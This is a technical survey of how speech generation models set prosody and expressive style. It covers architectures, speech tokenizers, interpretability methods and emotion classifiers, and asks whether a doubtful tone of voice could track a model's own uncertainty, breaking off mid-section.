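# Where Speech Generation Models Decide Tone of Voice, and Whether It Reflects Their Uncertainty

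## How a speech model produces a voice, and where style could be set

Speech generation models are neural networks that produce spoken audio. Some read aloud text that a user supplies, and others hold a conversation, taking in speech and answering in speech. Prosody is the pitch, timing, loudness and pausing of speech, as distinct from its words. All speech has prosody, so a model has to set it even when nobody has asked for a particular delivery. Expressive style is the overall manner of delivery, including prosody, voice quality (breathy, creaky, tense) and the emotion a listener hears.

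Suppose someone asks a voice assistant when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers "1869". It might say this flatly and quickly, or after a pause and with rising pitch, as if it were a question. The transcript would be the same either way. The difference could come from the part of the system that arrived at the date, the part that turned the date into a sequence of sound codes, or the part that turned those codes into audio. The reason for the tone matters as much as where it was set. A doubtful tone might reflect semantic uncertainty, meaning the model's uncertainty about which answer is right, but it might also come from a recording the model was imitating or echo how the user asked the question.

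### From the question to the waveform

Most systems produce an answer in roughly the same stages, though they divide those stages differently. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang et al., 2025) describes spoken language models in terms of four parts: a speech encoder, an adapter, a sequence model and a decoder.

The user's question arrives as a waveform, a long list of numbers that trace the pressure of the sound. An encoder compresses the waveform into vectors. The encoder described in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) takes in 16,000 samples a second and produces one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds of audio. These vectors can still hold the user's tone of voice. An adapter then converts them into a form the language model can take as input.

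The language model is a transformer, in which each layer reads a running internal state, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Any information the system uses to answer, including any sign that 1859 was nearly as likely as 1869, must be somewhere in this state. The model then writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each token from a list of probabilities. The text doesn't preserve those probabilities, so if the model samples "1869" at 40%, with "1859" at 35%, the text is the same as if "1869" had been at 99%.

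The next stage generates speech tokens, a fixed set of codes that each stand for a short stretch of sound. A codec turns audio into these tokens and back, and a language model predicts them one after another, as a text model predicts words. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) uses eight codes for each 80-millisecond frame, or 100 a second, while the same second of English takes three or four text tokens. The extra tokens leave room for what spelling omits. They also set the timing. When every frame covers the same length of time, the number of frames in a word determines how long it lasts, and a pause is a run of frames that decode to near silence. If the assistant hesitates before "1869", that hesitation is already in the tokens.

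The acoustic renderer turns speech tokens into detailed sound. It is often a flow-matching network, which starts from random noise and moves it in small steps towards a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Another network then converts the spectrogram into the final waveform. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes this arrangement. Six months later, the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) replaced the flow-matching stage with a small convolutional network that decodes the tokens directly. This was possible because the new tokens had several layers of codes per frame and held more acoustic detail, so the last stage presumably determines less of the delivery.

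### Four designs

The oldest design is a chain. A speech recogniser transcribes what the user said, a text language model composes a reply, and a text-to-speech system reads it out. Arora and colleagues call this cascade a strong baseline for many tasks. However, the transcript drops the user's emotion and prosody, and with them things like sarcasm, where the delivery reverses the meaning of the words. The language model also outputs only text. If it nearly answered 1859, the text-to-speech system can't detect that unless the reply contains a hedge such as "I think", or an engineer has added a side channel such as a style tag. Style can therefore enter a chain through the wording and punctuation of the reply, through a tag, or through the delivery that the text-to-speech system learned in training. Défossez and colleagues add that a typical chain takes several seconds to respond, while human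 speakers across ten languages average 230 milliseconds.

A text-to-speech model with a language-model core does only the last part of that job, but in two steps of its own. CosyVoice 2 is the example that recurs in experiments on emotion. Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, write its two steps as

$$z = f_{\text{SLM}}(x, c_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m = f_{\text{CFM}}(z, c_{\text{ref}}, v)$$

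where $x$ is the text, $c_{\text{ref}}$ a reference recording, $z$ the speech tokens, $v$ a vector that summarises the speaker's voice, and $m$ the spectrogram. The first function is a 24-layer language model built on the text model Qwen2.5, and the second is a 56-layer flow-matching renderer that runs ten refinement steps. The reference recording appears in both formulas, so a gloomy clip can colour the output twice. Besides the clip, style can come from the text itself and from the random sampling of the tokens. A model like this never worked out the date, though. A user supplied "1869", and the most its language model could hold is some leftover sense, from its text training, of whether the sentence is plausible. That limits what any experiment on a text-to-speech model can say about a voice that tracks the speaker's own doubt.

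In a third arrangement, the reply model passes more than text to the voice model. The Qwen models call these the Thinker, which composes the answer, and the Talker, which generates the speech tokens. In the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, the Talker receives the Thinker's hidden states together with the text. The report's reasoning is that the voice starts before the sentence is complete, so the Talker needs early information about tone and attitude, which the hidden states carry implicitly. It still needs the text because hidden states group words by meaning, and two words with nearly the same meaning can sound nothing alike. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* then dropped the hidden states for text, on the ground that text tokens and their embeddings hold equivalent information, but kept the link for audio and visual features. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) does pass hidden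 states across, adding them to the text embeddings that enter its voice model, CosyVoice 2. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026) keeps the two-part design, as does *XBot-Omni* (2026), a model for robots and other embodied systems. Style can be set in more places here than in a chain. It can come from the reply's wording, the conversation so far, features of the user's voice, a prompt addressed to the Talker alone, the Talker's own sampling, and the renderer. Where the Talker also receives hidden states, it can receive whatever they hold about a rival date.

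Moshi, from the French laboratory Kyutai, puts everything in one full-duplex model, meaning one that listens and speaks at the same time. *RetroThinker* (2026) sums it up as three parallel streams: the user's audio, the system's own text (its "inner monologue") and the system's own audio. Every 80 milliseconds a large transformer condenses all three streams so far into one vector, $z_s$. The model picks the frame's text token from that vector, and a smaller transformer then produces the audio codes in order, each with access to $z_s$ and to the tokens already chosen for the frame. In the notation of Défossez and colleagues, the scores for the $k$-th token at step $s$ are

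$$\ell_{s,1} = \text{Lin}(z_s), \qquad \ell_{s,k} = \text{Tr}_{\text{Depth}}(z_s, V_{s,1}, \dots, V_{s,k-1}) \quad (k > 1)$$

The same vector, $z_s$, therefore feeds the choice of both word and sound. If something in $z_s$ makes 1869 only slightly more likely than 1859, it is also available when the model generates the codes that shape the delivery, but the architecture doesn't show whether it affects them. Style could also come from the user's audio, which the model takes in continuously, or arise in the smaller transformer. Either of Moshi's outputs, text or audio, can also guide the other, depending on their timing in training. If the text runs two seconds ahead of the audio, the network becomes a text-to-speech system in which the words determine the sound, and if the audio runs ahead, it becomes a speech recogniser. The delay is zero in conversation.

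### Imposed and selected style

In any of these designs, "1869" can come out sounding doubtful in two ways. Someone outside the model can impose the style with a reference clip or an instruction to sound unsure, or the model can select it from context without being asked. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes both in a single component, the Talker. Style can be imposed through the Talker's own system prompt, which can hold a written description of a voice or a sequence of audio codes to imitate. The Talker also receives the conversation's history, which, according to the report, lets it adjust prosody, loudness and emotion as the conversation develops. That would be selected style, but the claim is about what the design permits, and whether it happens has to be measured separately.

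Moshi's training shows that a model can be taught a tone of voice separately from uncertainty. An actor recorded monologues for Kyutai in a wide range of styles, and the list of 92 styles used in fine-tuning includes "confident", "doubtful" and "hesitant". In some of the synthetic training dialogues, the user asks for a particular voice and a sentence or poem about some subject. Défossez and colleagues chose the voice and the subject independently at random. A model can learn from such dialogues to sound doubtful on request, but they give it no reason to connect a doubtful voice with an uncertain fact. The seven million hours of audio in Moshi's earlier training might have taught it that connection, since people on recordings do hesitate when they are unsure, but we can't tell from the training recipe whether the model still had it after fine-tuning.

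Most experiments on the internals of speech models impose an emotion, usually with a recording, so that the researcher knows what to look for. Finding sadness in the middle layers of a model that is imitating a sad clip shows how the model carries a style it was given. To find where an unprompted style would start, researchers need an experiment that doesn't supply one.

### Reading and changing internal states

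A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's internal state. To probe for emotion, a researcher collects states from many clips with known labels, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) fits one probe per layer of Moshi, using 60 clips per emotion. It holds out two of the ten speakers each time, because a probe tested on voices from its training data might score well by recognising the speaker rather than the emotion. It also reduces each 4,096-number state to 30 components first, because a probe trained on only 240 full states could fit almost any pattern by chance. If a probe succeeds on new speakers, information about emotion is present at that layer, though later layers may not use it.

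Steering changes the model's output by adding a chosen direction to its internal state while it runs. Both Wang and colleagues and Kuli get the direction by subtraction, taking the average state on emotional clips and removing the average state on neutral ones:

$$v_e = \text{mean}(h \mid e) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{neutral})$$

During generation, researchers add a multiple of the vector $v_e$ to the model's state at selected layers and score the resulting speech. If the voice sounds sadder but the words stay the same, changing that state changes the delivery. Adding a large vector in any direction can distort speech, so a careful study also tests random vectors of the same size. Even with that control, the added vector may put the model in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use.

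Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The researcher has the model produce "1869" firmly in one run and doubtfully in another, copies the state at one layer and moment from the doubtful run into the firm one, and lets the firm run continue. If the delivery turns doubtful, the copied state was enough to cause the change. Repeating this across layers and moments shows where the delivery can be influenced. An advantage over steering is that the copied state occurred naturally, although not in the context it is copied into.

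Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that a single number in an internal state rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each state as a few active features from a large learned set, and to rebuild the state from them. Some features activate on something recognizable, perhaps laughter or a raised voice. Like a probe's result, this shows that the feature correlates with the property. Turning the feature up or down and scoring the resulting speech gives the same kind of causal evidence as steering.

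None of these methods alone shows that a model normally uses a given route. A probe can detect information about emotion that no later part of the model uses. Steering and patching can change the voice through a route that the model doesn't use in ordinary conversation. For the doubtful "1869", a convincing case would need to show that the state differs without intervention between questions that are easy and hard for the model, and that the voice differs with it while the words stay the same. Cancelling the difference in the state would also have to remove the difference in the voice.

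### Scoring emotion by machine

Experiments like these produce thousands of clips, too many for a panel of listeners to judge comfortably, so most use a classifier called emotion2vec to score them. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *emotion2vec*, trained it on 262 hours of emotional speech without using the labels. Two copies of the network process the same audio. One receives it with stretches masked out and is trained to match the other's internal representation, both frame by frame and for the whole utterance. A small classifier on top then learns the emotion labels. Researchers use the probability it assigns to a label such as "angry", or measure how close a generated clip is to real angry speech in the network's internal space. Kuli points out that agreement between these two measures is weaker support than it looks, because both come from the same model.

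The classifier's accuracy varies widely with the material. Ma and colleagues report 82.4% on RAVDESS, in which 24 actors perform eight emotions. On MELD, which is dialogue from the television series *Friends*, accuracy is 51.9%, or 28.0% when each of the seven emotions counts equally. Unfamiliarity cannot explain the gap, because the training audio included MELD but not RAVDESS. Some of the gap probably comes from the tests themselves. The RAVDESS clips were split at random, so the same actors could appear in both training and testing, while MELD is noisy and has 407 speakers. Acted speech is also not always easier to classify. Accuracy is 81.5% on Urdu talk shows with four emotions, but 61.2% on acted Italian.

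Kuli ran a later version, emotion2vec+ large, on real recordings from ESD, a collection of emotional speech whose English half has ten speakers and five emotions. The average probability for the correct label was 0.717 for angry clips, 0.633 for happy, 0.458 for surprise and 0.448 for sad. Sad clips scored almost as high on "neutral", at 0.392. A synthetic clip that scores 0.45 for sadness therefore matches the real sad recordings, so raw scores need to be compared with those for real speech. Cosine similarity also needs a baseline, because two unrelated real recordings already score 0.713. The classifier also labels silence as sad, so Kuli scores only clips with at least 1.5 seconds of voiced sound. This bias makes the classifier hard to use for studying hesitation, which consists largely of silence.

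Twelve of the 18 datasets in the emotion2vec study contain acted speech, as do CREMA-D, RAVDESS and IEMOCAP, which Wang and colleagues use alongside ESD. Acting is very useful because several people can say the same sentence in several emotions, so the wording doesn't affect the comparison. But the label usually records what the actor was told to do, and actors told to be angry tend to make the anger very clear. A direction built from such clips may capture exaggerated emotion and miss the mild irritation of a real phone call. Wang and colleagues try to capture subtler cases by treating disagreement between human raters as a measure of mixed emotion. This is sensible, although raters can also disagree because a clip is unclear. They use IEMOCAP as unfamiliar test material. Their steering directions were built without it, but the scorer's test is less independent because emotion2vec's training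 audio included IEMOCAP.

The emotion labels are the most serious limit for studying uncertainty. Both studies work with angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral speech, and neither scores doubt or confidence. A hesitant "1869" can therefore register only indirectly, perhaps as slightly less neutral and slightly more sad.

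## What speech tokens keep of tone and rhythm

A language model that generates speech can choose only between sounds that its tokens distinguish. If the tokenizer gives a firm "1869" and a doubtful one the same tokens, the model cannot choose between them, and any difference in tone has to come from the acoustic renderer. Tokenizers vary greatly in how much of this difference they keep.

### From waveform to codes

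A codec's encoder turns each short frame of audio into a vector, $x$. The codec also has a codebook, a learned list of $V$ vectors, and it replaces $x$ with the number of the closest one:

$$q(x) = \arg\min_{i \in \{1,\dots,V\}} \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2$$

That number is the token. The decoder later looks up $c_i$ and rebuilds the sound from it, so whatever distinguished $x$ from $c_i$ is gone. A single codebook is often too coarse. As Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, many codecs therefore use several in series, each encoding the error that the previous one left:

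$$x_1 = x, \qquad x_{j+1} = x_j - c^{(j)}, \qquad \hat{x} = c^{(1)} + c^{(2)} + \dots + c^{(Q)}$$

where $c^{(j)}$ is the entry in the $j$-th codebook closest to $x_j$. The first code gives a rough version of the frame and the later ones refine it.

Moshi's codec, called Mimi, has eight codebooks of 2,048 entries each and produces 12.5 frames a second. Picking one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, because $2^{11} = 2048$, so the whole stream comes to

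$$12.5 \times 8 \times 11 = 1100 \text{ bits per second.}$$

The same audio stored as 24,000 16-bit samples per second would take 384,000 bits per second, about 350 times as much. If "eighteen sixty-nine" lasts 1.2 seconds, it fills 15 frames, or 120 codes. A 400-millisecond hesitation before it adds five frames, or 40 codes.

### Tokens for words and tokens for sound

What survives this compression depends on the tokenizer's training. Some codecs are trained to reconstruct the original audio, and researchers call their codes acoustic tokens. Other tokenizers are designed to capture linguistic content. These often start from HuBERT, a network trained on unlabelled speech to predict masked stretches of it. The k-means clustering algorithm sorts HuBERT's internal vectors into a few hundred or a few thousand groups, and each vector's group number becomes its token. Researchers call these semantic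 tokens, but the name is misleading because they follow speech sounds much more closely than meaning.

CosyVoice's tokenizer also mainly encodes content. Its developers put the codebook inside a speech recogniser and trained the whole network to transcribe, which did little to preserve anything that doesn't help identify words. Mimi is a hybrid, in which training pushes the first codebook towards HuBERT-like self-supervised features and the other seven encode acoustic detail.

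Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, tested how content-oriented tokens respond to changes in pitch and loudness. They used signal processing to alter only one or the other in recordings of read sentences, then counted how many tokens changed. Raising the pitch of one word by 15% (about two and a half semitones) changed 5.9% of that word's tokens when they sorted HuBERT's final layer into 100 clusters, and 13.4% with 2,000 clusters. When two people read the same sentence, 44% of the tokens differed with 100 clusters and 71% with 2,000, after merging repeated tokens. Using more clusters therefore captures more emphasis, but also more of who is speaking.

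Making one word louder than its neighbours changed the tokens, but making the whole sentence louder changed almost none of them in three of the four networks, probably because those networks normalise the volume internally. Their tokens therefore look much the same whether someone mumbles a whole answer quietly or says it at full volume. The exception was emotion2vec. In its tenth layer, with 100 clusters, the pitch change altered 11.3% of tokens, compared with 5.9% for HuBERT.

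An, Ma and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Character-Level Prosody Control for Mandarin Speech Synthesis*. They altered the acoustics of recordings and found that CosyVoice 2's tokens changed less than those of the other three tokenizers they tried. They describe this result as hypothesis-generating, and their main experiment is consistent with it. They fine-tuned CosyVoice 2's language model on 5,858 hours of Mandarin, with symbols in the text that marked pitch, length, loudness and pauses, so they set the style themselves. The model learned timing well, stretching marked characters from 240 to 391 milliseconds and keeping its pauses within the intended ranges. But a "rising" symbol shifted pitch by only 11 Hz, compared with 6 Hz without it, although the training labels had marked only characters more than 100 Hz from the phrase average. The effect on loudness was so small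 that they left it out of the results.

This is roughly what we would expect if the number of tokens encodes duration while the tokens encode little pitch and almost no loudness. But the language model might have learned the pitch symbols badly for some other reason. Still, if CosyVoice 2 had to sound unsure through its tokens alone, pausing would be the easiest way.

### How much pitch and emotion survives

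The most useful recent measurements come from Huang, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Kanade*, which introduces a tokenizer of that name and compares it with a dozen others. They encoded audiobook recordings, rebuilt the audio, and correlated its pitch contour with the original's. They also trained a small transformer to predict pitch from the tokens, using only the most content-oriented layer where a codec has several. A selection of the results:

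| Tokens | Pitch correlation after rebuilding | Pitch correlation when predicted from content tokens |
|---|---|---|
| k-means, 25 per second | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Kanade, 25 per second | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| StableCodec | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| WavTokenizer | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Mimi, eight codebooks | 0.93 | 0.46 (first codebook only) |
| DualCodec | 0.95 | 0.78 (first codebook only) |

The gap between k-means tokens and the codecs is large, and the correlation of 0.67 probably overstates how much pitch information the k-means tokens keep. English intonation is partly predictable from the words, so a decoder can produce some of the right contour without any pitch in the tokens. Correlation also ignores the overall height and range of the voice, so it could still be perfect if a codec halved the pitch range of an excited voice.

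Speech rebuilt from StableCodec's codes scores the same as speech rebuilt from WavTokenizer's, but pitch is far easier to predict from WavTokenizer's codes. Even when a codec's decoder can recover information, the codes may mix it with other information in a way that a language model would need much more data to learn.

Mimi encodes pitch mostly outside its first codebook. The pitch of the rebuilt speech has a correlation of 0.60 with the original when only two codebooks are used, 0.87 with four, and 0.93 with all eight. Moshi's smaller transformer therefore produces much of a reply's intonation in its later steps, though the large transformer may still determine that intonation through $z_s$.

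All of these figures are for calm reading. On emotional recordings the correlation falls to 0.88 for DualCodec, 0.74 for WavTokenizer and 0.73 for Kanade. *AffectCodec* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites benchmark studies in which emotion classifiers did worse on speech that had passed through a codec, often even when overall sound quality was high, and worst on subtle emotion. Mimi has the same problem, since Moshi loses some emotion when it re-renders real recordings.

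*Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending* (2026) reports a result that looks much better. It passed the acted recordings of RAVDESS through the tokenizer and decoder of CosyVoice 3, a successor to CosyVoice 2, and compared each clip with its rebuilt version in emotion2vec's internal space. The average similarity was 0.944, which is high even compared with the 0.713 that Kuli measured between unrelated recordings. But this score covers the tokenizer and decoder together, so if the decoder also received the original clip as its reference, as CosyVoice 2's renderer can, some of the emotion may have bypassed the tokens.

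### What the renderer has to fill in

The renderer must give every frame of speech a pitch, loudness and voice quality. When the tokens don't specify these, it takes them from a reference clip or uses values typical of its training data.

*Phonological Tokenizer* (2026) fed tokens from expressive speech into a decoder trained on one speaker's recordings, which included no emotional speech. With tokens that focus on linguistic information, the decoder fell back on a neutral-sounding delivery whatever the style of the input. The paper's own tokenizer, which aims to keep prosody but drop the speaker's identity, carried the style across to the new voice. The evidence for this contrast is mainly a set of demonstration clips, but the result makes sense. If a sentence gets the same codes whether the speaker is frightened or bored, the decoder can only produce one reading of it.

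Kanade is designed to supply the missing information. It divides an utterance into a stream of content tokens and one global vector, meant to hold whatever stays constant, such as the speaker's timbre and the microphone. For voice conversion, Huang and colleagues combine one person's content tokens with another person's global vector, which produces the first person's words in the second person's voice. Kanade's content tokens carry enough prosody that the pitch contour of the converted speech correlates at 0.71 with the original speaker's. CosyVoice 2 reaches 0.64 in the same test, so its tokens, or the words they encode, preserve a fair amount of the melody even with a different reference clip.

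However, a global vector can't follow a change of mood. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt recordings in which the emotion switched partway through, some of the style leaked into Kanade's global vector, and the result sounded more uniform than the original. A reference clip in the renderer has a similar weakness if it acts mainly on the voice as a whole. It could make the entire answer about the Suez Canal sound hesitant, but it is poorly suited to keeping "The canal opened in" firm while making "1869" sound doubtful. A clip chosen for the speaker's voice may also carry over its emotion, because the renderer doesn't cleanly separate the two.

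### Whether the language model learns to use the tokens

Keeping tone in the tokens is only useful if the language model learns what the tokens mean. When speech codes are added to a text model, their embeddings (the vectors that represent them inside the model) usually start out random. In *Optimizing Speech Language Models for Acoustic Consistency*, Rohanian and Krauthammer (2025) instead computed each code's starting embedding from the average HuBERT features of the audio the code stands for. They left WavTokenizer and its 4,096 codes unchanged. A small extra training penalty kept the model's internal states close to HuBERT's features.

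Rohanian and Krauthammer then trained linear probes on the frozen language model. With the HuBERT initialisation, accuracy rose from 26.5% to 32.6% on one collection of environmental sounds and from 40.2% to 45.9% on another. It fell from 30.0% to 27.5% on emotional vocalisations and from 31.2% to 29.3% on acted Italian speech. They conclude that this initialisation favours content and loses prosodic detail.

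The results support this only weakly. Most of the gain in "content" came from sounds such as sirens and barking dogs, while accuracy on the one test of spoken content, recognising what a speaker wants, went from 8.0% to 8.1%. Accuracy on RAVDESS, which also tests acted emotion and holds the wording fixed, rose from 33.1% to 38.9%. The experiment does establish that two language models with identical tokens can represent tone differently, depending on how training began.

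Rohanian and Krauthammer also tested three finished models: two trained on speech alone, with 0.7 and 1.0 billion parameters, and one of 1.0 billion trained on interleaved speech and text. Their test, SALMON, checks which of two recordings a model assigns a higher probability, without asking it to produce a style. When one recording switched emotion halfway through, both speech-only models assigned the consistent one a higher probability 81.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the 7-billion-parameter SpiritLM. On changes of speaker, the 0.7-billion model scored 90.8%. Interleaving text lowered these scores to 73.0% for emotion and 83.5% for speaker.

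SALMON also tests whether models can tell if the emotion in a voice fits the words. The speech-only models scored 51.0% and 48.5% and the interleaved one 54.5%, where chance is 50% and people score 93.3%. These models could detect a change in tone but could barely judge whether the tone suited the words. A model would need at least that second ability to sound doubtful when it gives a doubtful date.

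### ProsodyLM: writing the prosody out

Another approach is to encode prosody in separate tokens. FACodec, for example, has separate codes for prosody, content and acoustic detail. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) uses FACodec's prosody codes, which mainly hold pitch, to score synthetic voices. *PROSODYLM* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaces learned codes with measurements that are easy to interpret.

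ProsodyLM writes each sentence twice. The plain text comes first. A prosody section follows, which goes through the sentence again word by word, giving the length of the pause before each word, the word itself, and five numbers:

- the average duration of its speech sounds
- its pitch range
- its median pitch
- the slope of its pitch
- its loudness

The system scales each of the five values to between 0 and 1 and rounds it to one of 512 levels, which become tokens in the language model's vocabulary. An optional token at the start records how unusual the sentence's prosody is overall. A hesitant "1869" would have a large pause value before it, a long duration and perhaps a rising slope, so a person could identify the hesitation by reading the sequence. A decoder adapted from the text-to-speech system StyleTTS 2 adds the finer detail and produces the sound.

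Qian and colleagues took the eight-billion-parameter version of the text model Llama 3.1 and trained it only to predict the next token on 29,900 hours of audiobooks, with no emotion labels or style instructions. For comparison, they trained other versions on the same audiobooks, replacing the prosody section with tokens from Mimi or from the dialogue model GLM-4-Voice.

The easiest test used ten neutral quotations, six descriptions and 20 voices. Each quotation was followed by a description, such as "he said in a high voice". A harder version described only the character, such as an excitable little fox, which a reader would expect to have a high voice. In both cases the model had to infer the delivery from the text. Another test gave the model two characters with contrasting voices and measured whether the contrast carried over to their next lines.

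| Measured difference | ProsodyLM | Mimi tokens | GLM-4-Voice tokens | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch, "high voice" minus "low voice" (Hz) | 18.5 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 115.4 |
| Pitch, when only the character implies it (Hz) | 21.9 | 5.8 | −3.4 | 30.6 |
| Speaking rate, "quickly" minus "slowly" | 1.48 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 4.36 |
| Pitch contrast carried into the next lines (Hz) | 47.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | – |

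ProsodyLM also learned contrastive focus. If one character mishears "pushed" as "dragged", the other replies that Isabella *pushed* the chair, with higher pitch on the corrected word and lower pitch after it. Across 40 such passages, ProsodyLM and GPT-4o made both pitch changes, but few of the other systems did. ProsodyLM didn't reliably carry a loudness contrast through a dialogue, though only StyleTTS 2 did better when the loudness was implied rather than stated.

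An understanding of prosody also emerged in ProsodyLM, though less strongly. Qian and colleagues gave the model a recording followed by a sentence such as "She emphasized", and measured how much more probable a word became when the speaker had stressed it. Its log-probability rose by 0.066, making the word about 7% more probable, against less than 1% for the other two tokenizers. In the emotion test, the log-probability of the correct word rose by about 0.20 for "sad" and for "excited", but only 0.02 for "angry" and 0.01 for "happy". The Mimi version came close only for sadness, at 0.15. In a listening test on audiobook passages, people rated ProsodyLM's prosody 4.07 out of 5, against 3.51 for StyleTTS 2 and 2.82 for the Mimi version.

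The version that used Mimi's tokens may have needed more training, since listeners rated its naturalness at only 2.34 and Moshi itself had seven million hours of audio. Its failure shows that a language model learns prosody slowly from such codes, which fits the difficulty of predicting pitch from Mimi's first codebook, but it doesn't show that Moshi never learned prosody. GPT-4o responded much more strongly than ProsodyLM to a described style, though it had far more training data and further tuning.

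None of these tests involved doubt. ProsodyLM would be convenient for studying it, because in speech continuation the same network writes the words and then sets their pauses and pitch. But the five numbers leave out voice quality, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. The model could pause before "1869" or raise the pitch on it, but it has no token for a breathy or creaky voice.

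## How the model that writes the reply passes style to the voice

ProsodyLM sets words and prosody in one network, but many voice assistants split that work between a reply model and a voice model. The voice model can use only the information it receives. If the reply model chose 1869 over 1859 by a narrow margin, that margin can affect the delivery only if some trace of it reaches the voice model.

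Developers have linked the words of a reply to the voice that speaks them in four ways. In the first three, a separate voice model receives the text of the reply alone, with a written instruction on how to say it, or with the reply model's hidden states (the vectors in its residual stream). In the fourth, one network's internal state determines both the words and the sound, so no style information needs to pass between models.

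### Text, with or without the conversation

The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* points out that passing only text to the voice model lets other software, such as a safety filter or a search tool, change the reply before anyone hears it. If the voice model also took hidden states, it would still receive the states of a sentence that the filter had deleted. Passing only text also lets developers give the two models separate system prompts, one for how the answer is written and one for how it sounds.

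The voice model often receives some of the conversation as well as the text of the reply. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (Alibaba Group, 2026) describes a system in which one model listens to the user and writes the reply as text, and a "context-aware voice renderer" then speaks it using the conversation history, voice cues and the acoustic context. These inputs could let the renderer soften its voice after the user has sounded upset, but none of them describes how sure the reply model was.

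A third component decides when the assistant starts speaking, stops, or resumes after an interruption. Its decision at time $t$ is

$$a_t = \pi(o_{\le t}, h_{<t}, s_t)$$

where $o$ is the audio heard so far, $h$ the history of the dialogue, and $s$ the state of the system, such as whether a tool is still running. The silence before "1869" therefore depends partly on a component that had no role in choosing the date. A listener might take a slow start for doubt when the system was only waiting to see whether the user had finished.

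*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* lists uncertainty among the factors that determine whether the assistant should answer, call a tool, ask for clarification, refuse or stay silent. The goals for how it should speak are about length, style, a consistent character and emotional fit. The only hesitation they cover is the user's, which the model learns to take into account. So an assistant that is unsure about the canal should look the date up or ask a question, but its style training doesn't include sounding unsure.

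### A written speaking instruction

*JoyAI-Talker* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a dialogue system built by the Chinese retailer JD.com, in which the reply model can write instructions for how its text is spoken. Before a stretch of text, the model can put a short instruction in ordinary language, enclosed in a pair of markers, that specifies emotion, speed, loudness, breathiness or other aspects of the delivery. It can also insert any of ten markers for particular sounds, including laughter, a sigh, an "uhm" and a questioning "ah", where each should occur.

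After a fixed prompt that defines the task, the voice model works with a single sequence:

$$[\,\text{spk},\; I^{l},\; t_1, \dots, t_N,\; s_1, \dots, s_M\,]$$

Here $\text{spk}$ is a vector for the assistant's voice, $I^{l}$ the local instruction, $t_1$ to $t_N$ the text, and $s_1$ to $s_M$ the speech tokens that the voice model generates. The voice model's hidden states guide a diffusion network that produces the spectrogram. Neither the voice model nor the diffusion network uses the reply model's hidden states. The instruction is optional, so the system can switch between a text-only link and a text-plus-instruction link from one stretch of speech to the next. Without an instruction, the voice model infers a style from the words.

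JD.com first trained the voice model on a large multilingual collection of read and spontaneous speech, along with expressive speech from films, television and other conversational media. The team used cues in the audio and video to write descriptions of how each person was speaking. It then needed the same range of expression in the assistant's own voice, and recording every combination of emotion, speed and loudness would have been impractical. So the team used voice conversion:

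$$\tilde{x}^{t} = \text{VC}(x^{s}, r^{t})$$

which takes an expressive performance $x^{s}$ and a sample of the target voice $r^{t}$, and produces the same performance in the target voice. Each converted clip became a training example, together with its words and the description of its delivery.

The film performances in the training data include hesitation, so the voice model has probably learned what hesitant speech sounds like and how people describe it. But the characters were the ones hesitating, and these examples give the model no way to connect hesitation with what the assistant knows. The assistant will sound unsure about the Suez Canal only if the reply model specifies a hesitant voice or the words of the reply suggest one.

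The reply model bases its instructions largely on the user. It estimates the user's gender, age and emotional state from the audio, writes these into a chain of thought, and then produces the reply and the instruction. JD.com tested these estimates both by asking the model for them directly and by reading them from its chain of thought as it composed a reply. Accuracy on emotion was 79.6% in the direct test and 72.8% in the chain of thought. Accuracy on gender fell from 98.2% to 89.3%, and accuracy on age hardly changed. If the 72.8% accuracy on emotion holds in use, more than a quarter of the instructions that respond to a user's emotion are based on a wrong estimate of it.

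To evaluate empathy, JD.com had a language model score replies from 1 to 10 on three English subsets of EchoMind, a benchmark of empathetic conversation. Empathy made up 30% of the overall score, and the rest covered logic, consistency with known facts, diversity and interaction. On the subset where the user's emotion varied, *JoyAI-Talker* reports an empathy score of 8.28, compared with 7.71 for Qwen3-Omni. On the subset where age varied, the scores were 7.49 and 7.03.

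These scores are for the text of the replies, so a kindly worded answer could score 8 even if the voice sounds flat. The paper mentions a separate acoustic assessment in its evaluation, and claims superior results on acoustic measures when describing its empathy method, but its results section has no figures for either. We therefore can't tell how closely the voice follows an instruction, or whether the style inferred without one suits the reply.

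JD.com's team also acknowledges that a link made of symbols can't carry continuous detail, such as the exact movement of the user's pitch or a very slight hesitation. But the instructions are easy to read. A researcher with access to them could count how often they specify a hesitant voice when the reply model answers correctly and when it answers incorrectly, without interpreting any vectors.

### Hidden states added to the text

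A hidden state can carry information that the reply model never puts into words. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, from Meta and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows how this link works in detail. For each text token, the voice model, CosyVoice 2, receives one vector:

$$u = e_{\text{text}} + \phi(h)$$

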